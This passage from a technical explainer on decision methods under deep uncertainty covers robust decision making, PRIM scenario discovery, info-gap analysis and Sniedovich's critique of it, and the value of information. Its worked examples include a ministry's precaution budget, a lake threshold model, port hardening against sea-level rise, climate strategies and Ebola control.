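| 12 | 4 | 11 | 10 | 9 |
| 20 | 5 | 11 | 11 | 10 |

Raising the regret tolerance from 10 to 12 lets the budget of 11 pass in all eleven futures and overtake the budget of 16, even though the evidence about the danger has not changed. At a tolerance of 10, the budget of 11 fails in two futures, by only 1.0 and 1.3, but each failure counts as much as the regret of 67 from spending nothing when the loss is 100.

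No fixed budget can pass in every future unless the tolerance is at least 11.1, the minimax regret from the previous section. With a lower tolerance, the ministry can compare budgets by how many futures they pass in, but many budgets can tie. At a tolerance of 10, every budget from about 11.6 to 18.4 passes in ten futures, so the count doesn't help the ministry choose within a range of almost $7 billion.

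RDM analysts sometimes use an absolute standard instead of regret. If the ministry required that prevention and preventable harm together cost no more than 35, the budget of 23 would pass in all eleven futures, 16 in ten, 11 in eight and 0 in four. An absolute limit suits a government that could not absorb a bigger loss, while regret suits one that mainly wants to avoid spending far too much or far too little. With either measure, the ministry should publish the counts for several tolerances, because someone could choose a single tolerance to favor a budget they already wanted.

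### Finding the conditions under which a plan fails

When only one input is uncertain, the table is enough to see where a budget fails. With five or thirty uncertain inputs, the analyst needs scenario discovery, a statistical search for a short description of the futures in which a budget fails. The usual algorithm is the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM).

The preventable loss is the expected harm times the share of it that spending can remove. For example, if the harm can be 10, 20 and so on up to 100, and the share 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%, there are 100 possible futures. With a tolerance of 10, a budget of 0 fails whenever the preventable loss is above about 31.5, which happens in 39 of the 100 futures.

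PRIM starts with a box around all 100 futures. It tries cutting a thin slice off each edge of the box (the lowest harms, the highest harms, the lowest shares, the highest shares) and keeps the cut that leaves the highest proportion of failures among the futures still inside. It then repeats this on the smaller box. Here the first six cuts remove every future with a harm of 30 or less or a share of 30% or less, none of which was a failure. Further cuts remove some failures along with the successes.

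| Box | Futures inside | Failures inside | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100 | 39 | 39% | 100% |
| Harm at least 40, share at least 40% | 49 | 39 | 80% | 100% |
| Harm at least 50, share at least 50% | 36 | 33 | 92% | 85% |
| Harm at least 60, share at least 60% | 25 | 25 | 100% | 64% |

Density is the proportion of futures in the box that are failures, and coverage is the proportion of all failures that the box contains. One usually rises as the other falls, so the analyst has to choose a balance between them. The third box would probably serve a minister best, because it can be summarized as "spending nothing is a bad mistake if the harm is at least 50 and at least half of it is preventable."

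The method is called patient because each cut is small. *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025) notes that small cuts are generally better but can trim the ends off a range that should have stayed whole, which would make an irrelevant input look relevant. Ott and Hapfelmeier (2017), who tested PRIM on clinical data, describe a second stage called pasting, in which the algorithm adds small slices back.

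The boxes in the example never fit exactly, because a box has straight sides and the real boundary is a curve (harm times share equals 31.5). If the analyst gives PRIM that product, the preventable loss, as an input, a single condition picks out all 39 failures and nothing else. Knowing how the model works therefore still helps, because an analyst who had derived Jones's first-dollar condition would know to try the product.

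### Revising the plan and showing the choice

*A General, Analytic Method for Generating Robust Strategies and Narrative Scenarios* treats scenario discovery as one stage in a loop. The analyst proposes a plan, finds the clusters of futures in which it is vulnerable, and then weighs the cost of hedging against them.

At a tolerance of 10, the budget of 16 is vulnerable only when there is nothing to prevent and the ministry wastes all 16. Changing the size of the budget doesn't help, because any budget small enough to pass in that future fails when the loss is 100. Instead, the ministry has to waste less of the money. If it spends the 16 on equipment that it can resell for two-fifths of the price when there turns out to be no danger, the regret in that future falls to 9.6 and the plan passes in all eleven futures. Often the best revision is a plan that starts small and grows if warning signs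 appear.

The last step is to show decision-makers what they would have to believe to justify each plan. We call the preventable loss serious if it is 40 or more, the level at which a budget of 0 starts to fail. We average each budget's regret separately over the seven serious futures and the other four, then use these averages to find the budget with the lowest average regret for any probability of a serious loss.

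| Probability that the loss is serious | Best of the four budgets |
|---|---|
| Below 3% | 0 |
| 3% to 42% | 11 |
| 42% to 98% | 16 |
| Above 98% | 23 |

An adviser who puts the probability at 5% should choose the same budget as one who puts it at 40%. Almost nobody should choose a budget of 23, even though it is the best one for the worst future on the list.

*Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) demonstrates the method on a choice between carbon taxes and subsidies for clean technology. The original study, published by Lempert and a colleague around 2000, tested four strategies (a tax, a subsidy, both, or neither) in 1,611 futures. All the futures reproduced the economic record from 1950 to 2000, but their projected emissions for the middle of this century differed by up to a factor of ten.

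The two strategies with a tax consistently did better than the other two. The tax alone was best if climate damage was low and new technology spread easily, and the combination was best otherwise. The combination was never much worse than the tax alone, but the tax alone could be much worse than the combination. Readers could use the final chart to see which strategy was better given their own probabilities for high damage and slow-spreading technology.

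Up to that point the study had examined only six of the model's thirty uncertain inputs. The researchers then used a search algorithm to look through the others for a plausible future that would overturn the conclusion. It ran for most of the time they spent writing the paper and found none. This practice is worth copying because it takes little more than computer time, though the result is only as reliable as the model.

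### A lake with an unknown threshold

Lempert and Collins (2007), in *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses*, compared robust rules with the alternatives using the example of a village beside a clear lake. Development makes the village richer but adds phosphorus to the water. Above some unknown level of phosphorus, the lake suddenly turns cloudy and may stay that way.

Lempert and Collins tested expected utility, a precautionary rule and three versions of robustness. One version trades some performance under the best estimate for less dependence on assumptions, another aims for acceptable results over a wide range of futures, and the third keeps options open. All three versions led to similar strategies. They concluded that robust strategies may be preferable to the optimum when uncertainty is deep enough and the set of available policies rich enough.

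ENGS 199.20's *Lab 4* (2025), a university exercise that rebuilds the model, helps explain both conditions. The rebuilt model does not reproduce all the published results, and one strategy had to be guessed from a chart, so its numbers are only illustrative.

In the model, the lake keeps a fifth of its phosphorus each year and receives 0.1 from nature plus the village's pollution, L. Below the threshold, it settles at a concentration of (0.1 + L)/0.8. Above the threshold, the lake also recycles 0.25 a year and settles at (0.35 + L)/0.8. The village gains 1 for each unit of pollution and loses 10 for every year the lake is cloudy. It believes the threshold is between 0.3 and 0.9, and probably near 0.8.

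If the village trusts that estimate completely, its best strategy is to start with pollution of 0.31, which takes the lake towards 0.51. If the threshold is really 0.3, the lake turns cloudy within about a year. It then can't recover, because even with no pollution it settles at 0.44.

The exercise compares this strategy with a cautious one that starts with almost no pollution. When the threshold is 0.9, the trusting strategy is worth 15 over a century and the cautious one 7. When it is 0.3, they are worth −311 and −17. The comparison then uses Lempert and Collins's first version of robustness, where z is the village's confidence in its estimate:

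weighted regret = z × (regret if the estimate is right) + (1 − z) × (regret if it is badly wrong)

If 0.9 counts as "right" and 0.3 as "badly wrong", the regret of caution is 8 and the regret of trust is 293. The two strategies tie when the odds that the estimate is right are about 37 to 1, so the village should trust the estimate and maximise expected utility only if it is more than 97% sure the estimate is right.

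The second condition, a rich set of policies, matters because, if the estimate is right, the cautious strategy gives up more than half of what development could have earned. Strategies in between, several of which Lempert and Collins included, can offer most of the protection while giving up less. Likewise, if the ministry could choose only between budgets of 0 and 23, it would miss the budget of 16, which passes in more futures than either.

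For the second version of robustness, Lempert and Collins counted a regret of 12 or less as acceptable. In the exercise, the trusting strategy's regret exceeds 12 whenever the threshold is below 0.6, while the cautious strategy's never does. According to the exercise, such cutoffs are arbitrary, and analysts often adjust them after seeing the results. With a cutoff of 7, the cautious strategy would fail at a threshold of 0.9.

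The villagers may also disagree about how much a clear lake is worth. *Engaging Multiple Worldviews With Quantitative Decision Support* (2020) addresses this disagreement with a new version of the lake model. It solves the problem separately for three worldviews, then judges each set of solutions from the standpoint of the other two. A ministry that has run its sweep once for each view of future generations could add that second step.

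### Whether to harden a port against rising seas

The Port of Los Angeles faced a choice closer to the ministry's, since it could either spend the money or not. In *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions*, Sriver, Lempert and colleagues (2018) asked whether the port should harden a container terminal against extreme sea-level rise at its next major upgrade. High-voltage cables run under the terminal floor, 2.8 metres above mean sea level. The terminals had not flooded in recent decades.

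Hardening would add about 1% to the cost of the upgrade. Without it, frequent flooding might force the port to rebuild the terminal years before it wore out. Five inputs were deeply uncertain: how fast melting ice might abruptly raise sea levels, when that rise would begin, how much worse storm surges might get, how long the terminal would last, and how much flooding the port would tolerate.

Sriver and colleagues ran 500 combinations of these five factors. For each combination, they averaged the results across 700 equally likely versions of the better-understood part of sea-level rise. Hardening failed a cost-benefit test in 327 combinations and passed in 173. In a few, it saved up to 20 times its cost.

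PRIM then found three conditions that together described most of the 173 cases in which hardening passed. The abrupt rise had to be faster the later it began, from at least 14 millimetres a year for a 2010 start to at least 26 for a 2050 start. The terminal had to last more than 50 years, and the spread of hourly sea levels around the yearly average had to widen by more than about 3%. Hardening passed in 109 of the 113 cases that met all three conditions (a density of 96%), and those 109 were 63% of all the passes. The port's tolerance for flooding made little difference.

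The study then found that hardening is worth paying for if the probability of this scenario is at least 7%. The threshold is low because wasting 1% is a small loss compared with writing off a terminal early.

Sriver and colleagues brought in the less certain climate evidence only at this stage. The first condition implies a sea about two metres higher by 2100, which has a probability of 14% under one set of projections and 16% under another. For the overall probability to reach 7%, the other two conditions would each need a probability of about two-thirds. The port had never kept a terminal for as long as 50 years, and the storm condition was at the high end of the evidence. So the port could reasonably decline to harden this terminal. An extended analysis of four of its facilities found one where hardening might be justified.

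A conventional analysis with a probability for almost every input gave the same advice. The chance that hardening would pay for itself was at most 16%, even for a terminal that lasted a century, and it did not exceed 1% until the lifetime passed about 50 years. Since both methods led to the same decision, RDM's advantage here was that it showed which facts would change the port's decision and kept well-supported estimates apart from guesses. RDM also took more work and judgement, and Sriver and colleagues accept that the conventional analysis is more streamlined for people who trust the probabilities.

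### Re-running optimal climate plans in 90 scenarios

*From optimal to robust climate strategies* (Ferrari, Carlino and colleagues, 2022) applied the same idea to an integrated assessment model with 57 regions. Earlier work had produced 360 paths of emissions cuts, each optimal for a particular set of assumptions. Ferrari and colleagues ran every path through 90 scenarios that varied population and income, climate sensitivity and estimates of climate damage, which gave 32,400 outcomes.

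They scored each outcome on welfare, temperature in 2100 and inequality between countries, and combined the scores across scenarios in four ways. One method used only the worst case, one used only the best case, one penalised variability, and one balanced the average against the worst case. For each goal, they chose the path whose worst ranking across the four methods was highest, then picked a fourth path as a compromise between the goals.

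All four paths cut emissions rapidly and kept warming below 2°C in 2100, including the two chosen for welfare and inequality. The original 360 paths varied much more. At world level the four differ only slightly, mostly after 2050, but what they require of particular regions differs greatly, especially for poor regions and those that warming hits hardest.

This is strong evidence that much of the spread among optimal plans comes from assuming that the planner knows the future. But the study covers only part of RDM, because Ferrari and colleagues chose among existing paths and did not design new ones to fix the failures. They also excluded from the start the paths in which countries don't cooperate, because those did worse on temperature and inequality, so the result applies to a world that cooperates on emissions. Two of the four scoring methods also average across scenarios, which always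 requires weights.

### Counting futures and hidden weights

Critics of RDM mainly object to its implicit weights. An analyst who reports that a budget passes in ten of eleven futures states no probabilities, but the count weights every future equally. The result therefore depends on which futures the analyst chose to include.

Suppose the ministry's analyst is unsure even of the order of magnitude of the preventable loss, and so lists 0, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. With the same tolerance of 10, a budget of 0 now passes in six of the eight futures, 11 in five, 16 in four and 23 in three. The ranking of budgets has almost reversed, and spending nothing looks like the robust plan. Info-gap analysis avoids this problem by working outwards from a single best estimate, but the analyst then has to defend that estimate.

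Lempert, with Sriver and colleagues, replies in the port study that the sample is meant to explore the range of possible results and "makes no statement about the relative likelihood" of its cases. Decision-makers bring in probabilities at the end, when they compare the evidence with the threshold. Instead of counting the futures in which a plan does well, RDM analysts can also count the plausible probability distributions under which it does well.

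The reply works well for studies that stop at a threshold. On the new list, a budget of 11 beats 0 once the probability of a serious loss reaches 15%, up from 3%, and 16 beats 11 once it reaches 46%, up from 42%. An adviser who puts the probability at 30% would therefore choose 11 on either list, whereas the count switches from favouring 16 to favouring 0.

Even a threshold depends on some equal weighting, because calculating it means averaging the futures within each group. Sriver and colleagues acknowledge this about their 7% threshold, but point out that if the cases with the largest savings were less likely than the rest, the threshold would be higher and the case against hardening stronger. This defence works only because they advised against spending, since the same doubt would have weakened a recommendation to harden.

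The reply does not apply to a report that presents the share of futures in which a budget passes as its finding. In the port study, hardening the terminal was the better choice in 35% of the cases, more than twice the highest probability that the conventional analysis gave for that outcome. A port manager who read the 35% as a probability would have hardened the terminal.

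## Info-gap analysis: how wrong the best estimate may be

In info-gap analysis, the analyst starts from a single best estimate, sets a result the budget must achieve, and works out how wrong the estimate could be before the budget falls short. The most robust budget tolerates the largest error. Adding or removing futures changed the ranking in the RDM example, but it can't here because info-gap analysis doesn't count futures. However, the ministry has to name a single best estimate, which is awkward when its model runs cluster around two different values.

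### The estimate, the range and the requirement

The method comes from engineering. Yakov Ben-Haim (2020), in *Lecture Notes on Robustness and Opportuneness*, introduces it with a beam that rests on a support at each end. An engineer has estimated the load, w, in newtons per metre, and knows the bending moment M at which the beam breaks, but doesn't know how far the real load may be from the estimate. If the load can be out by up to h at any point, the largest possible bending moment in a beam of length ℓ is (w + h)ℓ²/8. Setting this equal to M gives the biggest error that cannot break the beam:

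h = 8M/ℓ² − w

For example, if a 4-metre beam breaks at 4,000 newton-metres and its estimated load is 1,000 newtons per metre, the estimate can be too low by 1,000 newtons per metre before the beam breaks, so the real load could reach double the estimate.

Other uses of the method have the same parts. The analyst needs a best estimate, ũ, of whatever is uncertain. Around it lies a range of possible values, U(h), which contains only ũ when h is 0 and widens as h grows. The analyst never has to say how large h really is. There is also a required result, r. If R(q, u) is the result of decision q when the true value is u, the robustness of the decision is

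ĥ(q, r) = the largest h for which R(q, u) ≥ r for every u in U(h)

When a smaller result is better, as with a cost, the condition becomes R(q, u) ≤ r. A decision that would miss the requirement even if the estimate were right has zero robustness.

### Budgets for an estimated loss of 100

Suppose the ministry's best estimate of the preventable loss, L (called H in the previous section), is 100. A budget of x then gives a net gain over doing nothing of

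L(1 − e^(−x/10)) − x

If the estimate may be out by up to h, L lies between 100 − h and 100 + h. The gain rises with L, so the ministry only has to worry about the low end. Requiring a gain of at least r there and solving for h gives

ĥ(x, r) = 100 − (x + r)/(1 − e^(−x/10))

The table shows how much error each budget tolerates.

| Net gain required | Budget of 11 | Budget of 16 | Budget of 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
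| 0 (break even) | 83.5 | 80.0 | 74.4 |
| 20 | 53.5 | 54.9 | 52.2 |
| 40 | 23.6 | 29.8 | 30.0 |
| 60 | 0 | 4.8 | 7.8 |

If the ministry only needs to break even, the budget of 11 is more robust than the budget of 23, because a smaller programme breaks even at a smaller loss. The budget of 23 is more robust if the ministry requires a gain of 40. The two are equally robust when the required gain is about 23.4.

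Spending nothing gains exactly 0 whatever the loss turns out to be, so it always breaks even but never meets a higher requirement. A ministry that sets the requirement at zero has therefore already chosen a budget of zero. This mistake is easy to make because "at least don't lose money" sounds like a harmless minimum.

For any requirement above zero, the most robust budget is the best budget for the smallest loss at which the requirement can be met. A required gain of 40 is possible only if the loss is at least 69.4, and the best budget for that loss is 19.4. The most robust budget falls to about 15 for a requirement of 20 and to 11.5 for a requirement of 10.

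The tolerances shrink down each column. Ben-Haim shows that this always happens as requirements get tougher, and that a decision has no robustness at its own predicted result. The budget of 23 has the highest predicted gain, 67, but if the ministry insists on 67, any overestimate of the loss means failure. Hall (2010), in *Robust Decisions Under Uncertainty*, told a seminar at the London School of Economics that robustness usually means accepting a lower predicted gain. Here, choosing a budget of 11 instead of 23 lowers the predicted gain by 11 and adds 9 to the error the ministry can tolerate and still break even.

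### The case for the method

In *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed* (2012), Ben-Haim argues that the worst-case rule works only when analysts can identify a meaningful worst case. Planning for every event the laws of science permit may produce a plan too cautious to be useful, and when a process is changing or poorly understood, nobody can draw a sensible line between extreme events and impossible ones. His examples are long-range climate change and the release of a new species into an ecosystem. In such cases the analyst has models but can't say how wrong they might be. An info-gap analysis needs neither a bound on the error nor probabilities.

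Ben-Haim also argues that the right choice depends on what the decision-maker needs. Suppose a health service can keep an old, well-understood treatment or adopt a new one that looks better but is much less certain. The service should keep the old treatment if it reliably meets the need and switch if it clearly falls short. Choosing by predicted result alone ignores the difference in uncertainty. In the ministry's example, a finance minister who needs only a modest return and a civil-protection minister who needs a large one could accept the same estimate and still want different budgets.

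He also claims that the more robust choice is often the one more likely to succeed, even though it is found without using probabilities. The example supports this. A budget of 11 breaks even whenever the loss is at least 16.5, and a budget of 23 whenever it is at least 25.6, so the budget of 11 is at least as likely to break even, whatever the probabilities are. This is a strong point in the method's favour, and it holds even if the estimate of 100 is poor. If the estimate were 50, both tolerances would fall by 50 and their order would stay the same.

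The argument is weaker when a second input is uncertain. The 10 in e^(−x/10) sets how quickly the remedy works, and a larger number means a slower remedy. Suppose the ministry requires a gain of 20. If only the loss is in doubt, the budget of 11 is slightly more robust than the budget of 23 (53.5% against 52.2%). If the estimated loss may be too high and the 10 too low by the same percentage, the budget of 23 still meets the requirement with errors of up to 46%, compared with 42% for the budget of 11. If the analyst lets the error in the 10 grow a tenth as fast as the error in the loss, the budget of 11 is again more robust, by about half a percentage point.

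So somebody has to decide how fast the errors grow relative to each other. That amounts to judging which errors are more plausible, and it's hard to see what that judgement would be based on if the advisers knew nothing about likelihoods. Ben-Haim himself says that the link between robustness and probability holds in many situations but not in all.

### Starting from an estimate of zero

The ministry's runs also cluster around a budget of zero, so an adviser could just as reasonably take L = 0 as the best estimate. If that estimate is right, any positive budget loses money, so only zero spending is sure to break even. No budget gains 40 under this estimate, so they all have zero robustness for that requirement and the method can't rank them.

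Ben-Haim's second measure, opportuneness, covers good surprises. It is the smallest error in the estimate that would make some very good result possible, so a lower figure is better. Starting from L = 0, a gain of 40 becomes possible for a budget of 23 if the estimate is wrong by 70, and for a budget of 11 if it is wrong by 76. He suggests using opportuneness to choose between options that are about equally robust. It would be odd to base a precautionary budget on it, since for the ministry a "good surprise" here is the discovery of a large preventable danger.

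The result changes again if the ministry measures total cost instead of net gain. Suppose the doubt is about the size of the danger, and the ministry wants spending and remaining harm together to stay under 30. The high end of the range now matters, because a bigger danger costs more. The condition x + h·e^(−x/10) ≤ 30 gives

ĥ(x) = (30 − x)·e^(x/10)

| Budget | Largest loss at which total cost stays within 30 |
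|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0 |
| 11 | 57.1 |
| 16 | 69.3 |
| 20 | 73.9 |
| 23 | 69.8 |

The most robust budget is 20 for an adviser whose best guess is that there is no danger, and 19.4 for one who expects a loss of 100 and wants a gain of 40. The first adviser would therefore recommend spending slightly more than the second. The second adviser cannot use the first's requirement, because at a loss of 100 even the best budget has a total cost of 33.

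When the requirement is a limit on total cost, relaxing it raises the budget. If the ministry accepts a total cost of up to 40, the most robust budget is 30, because the extra spending guards against larger dangers. For any limit above 10, the most robust budget is 10 below the limit, so the choice of limit determines the budget. When the requirement is a minimum net gain, relaxing it lowers the budget.

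Total cost and net gain give different results only when the size of the danger is in doubt. If everyone agrees that the danger is 100 and the doubt is about how much of it the remedy can prevent, total cost is 100 minus the net gain. A limit of 30 on total cost is then the same as a required net gain of 70, which no budget can achieve even if all of the danger is preventable.

### Sniedovich's objection

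The method's most persistent critic is Moshe Sniedovich, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne. *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty* (Sniedovich, 2007) proves that info-gap theory is a special case of the worst-case rule, although Ben-Haim's 2006 book had described the theory as "radically different from all current theories of decision under uncertainty".

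The proof can be described as a game. The ministry chooses a budget and names an error, h. An opponent then picks any loss within h of the estimate. If the budget meets the requirement, the ministry scores h, and otherwise it scores zero. A ministry that spends 23 and needs a gain of 40 should name an error of 30, since the opponent can make the budget fail at any larger error. The worst-case rule chooses the budget and error with the best guaranteed score, and this gives the info-gap answer.

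The proof shows that the mathematics isn't new, but the two methods can still give different budgets in practice, because the worst-case rule is normally applied to gains or costs, not to a score of this kind. If the loss can be anything from 0 to 100, the worst-case rule applied to net gain gives a budget of zero, while info-gap analysis with a required gain of 40 gives 19.4.

Sniedovich's other objection, which matters more to a ministry, is that under severe uncertainty the estimate is poor and probably quite wrong, so there is little point in checking a budget only against values near it. He proves that the robustness figure stays the same however far the possible values extend beyond the range the budget tolerates. In the example, a budget of 23 with a required gain of 40 tolerates an error of 30 whether the loss could be as low as 60 or as low as zero, even though the budget is nearly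 safe in the first case and a gamble in the second.

His example is an investor who splits money between two assets and needs a return of at least 10 per unit invested. If the estimated returns are 16 and 14, the most robust plan puts 60% into the first asset. If the estimates are both 20, the most robust plan splits the money equally and tolerates almost twice as much error (14.1 against 7.2). Changing the estimates from 10 and 20 to 20 and 10 moves the share in the first asset from nothing to everything. An investor with no idea what the returns will be has no reason to prefer any of these estimates, and so no reason to prefer any of the plans.

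Sniedovich concludes that info-gap analysis can't be reliable under severe uncertainty, because it then covers only a small neighbourhood of a bad guess. If the estimate is good enough for the analysis to be reliable, the uncertainty isn't severe. In *Fooled by Local Robustness* (2012), he identifies the method's robustness measure with the "radius of stability", which is how far a system can be disturbed before it stops meeting a condition. His site *Risk Analysis 101* dates that idea to around 1960. He accepts it as a measure of small disturbances.

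For the ministry, this objection is strongest where the runs split. The budget of 23 breaks even as long as the estimate of 100 is off by no more than 74, but the other peak is at zero, 100 away. No positive budget can break even there, and the robustness figure does not show that a third of the runs may be at that peak.

### The replies

Ben-Haim calls Sniedovich's discussion tendentious and says it misses the point. Decision-makers can use the worst-case rule to find how bad things could get. They can use info-gap analysis to find how wrong the models can be before the outcome becomes unacceptable, which is worth knowing when nobody can bound the error. He also rejects the label "local", since confidence is justified only near the estimate if the tolerated error is small but over a wide range if it is large, and the analyst has to judge whether it is small or large.

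That is a fair description of how an engineer would use the beam formula, since an engineer who finds that a beam can carry double its expected load has some idea of whether loads ever double. A ministry may have no such experience with pandemics or AI. Its advisers can't judge whether 74 is a large error without a view on how far off the estimate could be, and the method's main attraction was that it didn't require such a view.

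The civil engineer Jim Hall and his co-authors instead added an assumption. According to Sniedovich (2011), in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory*, Hall and Harvey wrote in 2009 that values are assumed to become less likely the further they are from the estimate. A year later, Hine and Hall assumed that the true value lies in a cluster around the estimate, and that only the size of the cluster is unknown. Their paper on floods in the catchment of the River Trent in England, *Information-gap analysis of flood model uncertainties and regional frequency analysis*, used ordinary statistics for the natural variation in floods and info-gap ranges for the gaps in knowledge.

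Sniedovich replied that none of Ben-Haim's books contains this assumption, and that needing it is an indictment of the theory. He is right that it changes the theory, because a claim about which values are less likely is a claim about probability, even when it includes no numbers. But the assumption also makes the method much easier to defend. For a river with decades of measurements, it is reasonable to think the true value is near the estimate. In the three-world example the assumption is false, because the preventable loss is either 100 or 0 and never near the middle.

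Jones's sweep is a less clear case. His inputs vary smoothly, so an analyst could reasonably build an info-gap range around their middle values. It would be a mistake to treat the two clusters of best budgets as rival estimates, because the runs that produced them do not form two separate groups.

The dispute continued in January 2022, when Sniedovich's *Review 2-2022* criticised Ben-Haim's chapter on info-gap theory in a 2019 book on deep uncertainty.

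### Info-gap analysis and RDM on the same climate problem

The best-known comparison of the two methods is *Robust Climate Policies Under Uncertainty* (Hall, Lempert and colleagues, 2012), written by people who had helped to develop or apply them. It uses both methods to judge alternative paths for greenhouse gas emissions when the climate may have a threshold and policymakers may learn about it over time.

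According to Sniedovich's review of a 2011 draft, the study compared four emissions strategies in 2,662 futures, each a different combination of values for four uncertain quantities. It used a version of DICE with an unknown threshold for the collapse of the Atlantic circulation. McInerney, Lempert and Keller (2012) had also used that model to compare decision rules, in *What are robust strategies in the face of uncertain climate threshold responses?*

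Hall and colleagues found that the two methods led to "similar but not identical" policy recommendations. Both methods describe the future as a set of plausible cases and look for strategies that don't depend much on which case comes true. They differ in the order of their steps and in how they treat losses, gains and imprecise information about probabilities. The 2011 draft added that neither method strictly ranks the options, and that both summarise trade-offs for decision-makers to weigh. Sniedovich objected to this as well, quoting advice to choose the most robust option that appears in several info-gap papers and in Ben-Haim's books. His quotations are accurate, although one of the passages from Ben-Haim also recommends exploring how the preferred option changes with the requirement.

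Sniedovich also questioned measuring robustness outwards from an estimate when the whole problem has only four strategies and 2,662 futures. A computer can check all 10,648 results. The objection seems right. When the futures are already listed and the model has been run in each of them, the analyst should look at all the results. Info-gap analysis has more to offer when there is no natural list of futures, or when the model is so slow that the analyst can run it in only a few futures near the estimate.

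In the ministry's example, info-gap analysis can use the same regret limit as RDM, but the budget it favors depends on the starting estimate of the loss. With a regret limit of 10, all budgets between about 11.6 and 18.4 tied on the RDM count. If an info-gap analyst uses that limit and starts from an estimate of 100, the most robust budget is about 18, which keeps regret within 10 for any loss from about 10 to 190. If the estimate is 0, the most robust budget is 10, which keeps regret within the limit for any loss up to about 85.

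With regret as the measure, changing the best estimate from one peak to the other moves the budget from $18 billion to $10 billion under the same requirement. Neither figure is close to the $0 or $23 billion recommended in the runs. A ministry that can't say which peak is its best estimate could run the analysis from both and limit its discussion to budgets between the two results, which would narrow the range under debate from $23 billion to $8 billion.

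## Value of information: when to study first and when to spend in stages

All the rules so far set a budget from what the ministry knows today. The ministry can also pay to learn more, for example by funding research into the danger or trials of the remedy. The value of information is how much this new knowledge would improve the outcome of its decision on average. The ministry has to weigh that value against the price of the research and the harm that may happen before the results arrive.

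### What a perfect answer is worth

Suppose a study could tell the ministry which of the three worlds it is in before it spends anything. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is

EVPI = (expected cost of the best single budget) − (expected cost if the ministry learns the world first)

At p = 50%, the best single budget is $16.1 billion, which leaves $20 billion of harm if the danger is preventable. The expected cost is 16.1 + 0.5 × 20 = $26.1 billion, excluding unpreventable harm, which is the same whatever the ministry spends. A ministry that knew whether the danger was preventable would face a total cost of $33 billion if it was and spend nothing if it was not, for an expected cost of $16.5 billion. An immediate and certain answer is therefore worth up to 26.1 − 16.5 = $9.6 billion.

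For any p above 10%, the same steps give

EVPI = 10·ln(10p) + 10 − 33p

Below 10%, the best single budget is zero and the EVPI is 67p.

| p | Best single budget | EVPI |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 3.3 |
| 20% | 6.9 | 10.3 |
| 30% | 11.0 | 11.1 |
| 50% | 16.1 | 9.6 |
| 80% | 20.8 | 4.4 |
| 90% | 22.0 | 2.2 |

An answer is worth little when p is near 0 or 1, because the ministry would probably do roughly the right thing without it. Its value peaks when p is 30%, at 11.1, which is also the minimax-regret budget.

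The two figures match because the EVPI is the expected regret of the best single budget. A budget of $11.1 billion has a regret of $11.1 billion in every world, so its expected regret is $11.1 billion whatever p is. The best single budget's expected regret can't be higher, so the EVPI never exceeds $11.1 billion. It reaches that limit at p = 30%, where the best single budget is itself $11.1 billion. Advisers who can't agree on p can therefore agree that no research into which world they are in is worth more than $11.1 billion.

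The match between peak EVPI and minimax regret depends on being able to set the budget at any level. For the sea wall, which works only when complete, the EVPI peaks at 15, when p is 25%, but the minimax regret is 20. The minimax regret is still a ceiling on what research is worth, though a looser one.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) uses regret in this sense for AI regulation. The regulator must commit to a rule before knowing how well AI safety technology will work. The paper considers a baseline and twelve alternative cases for the technology. A rule's regret in each case is the extra probability of catastrophe compared with the best rule for that case. The regulator then uses minimax regret, choosing the rule whose largest regret is smallest. If regulators could learn about the technology before committing, the knowledge could lower the expected probability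 of catastrophe by at most that largest regret.

### Learning about one input

Most research settles only part of the question. Its value is

value = (expected cost of the best budget now) − Σ P(k) × (expected cost of the best budget after answer k)

where k runs over the possible answers and P(k) is the chance of getting each one. If the answers identify the world exactly, this is the EVPI.

Suppose the ministry puts the chance that the danger is real at 40% and the chance that the remedy works at 50%, so p is 20%. Research on the danger has a 40% chance of showing that it is real, which would raise p to 50%. Otherwise p falls to zero. A trial of the remedy has a 50% chance of success, which would raise p to 40%. The research is worth 6.5 by the formula, and the trial is worth 5.0.

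The two values add up to 11.5, more than the 10.3 that a complete answer is worth, because either study alone may show that spending is pointless, in which case the other adds nothing. For a given p, it is worth more to research whichever input is more doubtful.

Research that can't change the budget is worth nothing to the ministry. For example, the harm in the world with no remedy might be 100 or 1,000, but the best budget in that world is zero either way, so the figure doesn't affect the decision even if people disagree about it.

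### Which unknowns mattered for Ebola

The 2014 Ebola outbreak in West Africa led to an intense dispute of this kind, because published models gave very different forecasts of the number of cases. Li, Bjørnstad and colleagues (2017), in *Essential information*, rebuilt 37 of these models and ran them all from the same starting point of 10 infectious people in a population of 10,000. The forecasts ranged from 184 cases to 9,887.

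They then used each model to rank five ways of fighting the disease, assuming that each measure would change the relevant rate by 30%. The models' rankings agreed much more than their projections of how bad the outbreak would be. Safer funerals came first in 22 models and reducing transmission in the community in 10.

Learning which model was right would have cut the expected number of cases by 11%. In the real outbreak, that would have meant about 3,300 fewer cases and 1,600 fewer deaths. Li and colleagues grouped the models in two ways to see where the gain came from. Learning only whether the right model structure treats hospitals and funerals separately would have cut expected cases by 9%. Learning only whether the outbreak would be large or small would have cut them by about 1%.

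The 9% figure needs some caution. Many of the models did not represent hospitals or funerals separately, so the researchers had to approximate the measures aimed at them. They accept that this may explain some of the disagreement between structures. They also weighted the 37 models equally, although 17 share the simplest structure, and ignored the cost of each measure.

*Concurrent assessment of epidemiological and operational uncertainties for optimal outbreak control* (Li, Ferrari and colleagues, 2019) added cost to the analysis. The study grouped the measures into three sets and gave each set three possible curves linking money to results. The resulting 27 combinations, run with 37 models, gave 999 scenarios at each of three budgets. The table shows expected cases per 10,000 people.

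| Budget | Cases with the best single choice | Avoided by learning everything | Avoided by learning the right model | Avoided by learning what money buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1,829 | 343 | 185 | 206 |
| Medium | 881 | 366 | 296 | 115 |
| High | 621 | 356 | 326 | 30 |

In the analysis by Li and colleagues, full information avoids about 350 cases at every budget. They report this gain as a percentage, which rises from 18.7% at the low budget to 57.3% at the high one, and conclude that information is especially useful when budgets are large. But the percentage rises mainly because a bigger budget leaves fewer cases to start with.

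The most valuable type of information changes with the budget. With little money, learning what each measure achieves for its cost is worth slightly more than learning how the disease spreads. With plenty of money, it is worth less than a tenth as much.

### Studies that can be wrong

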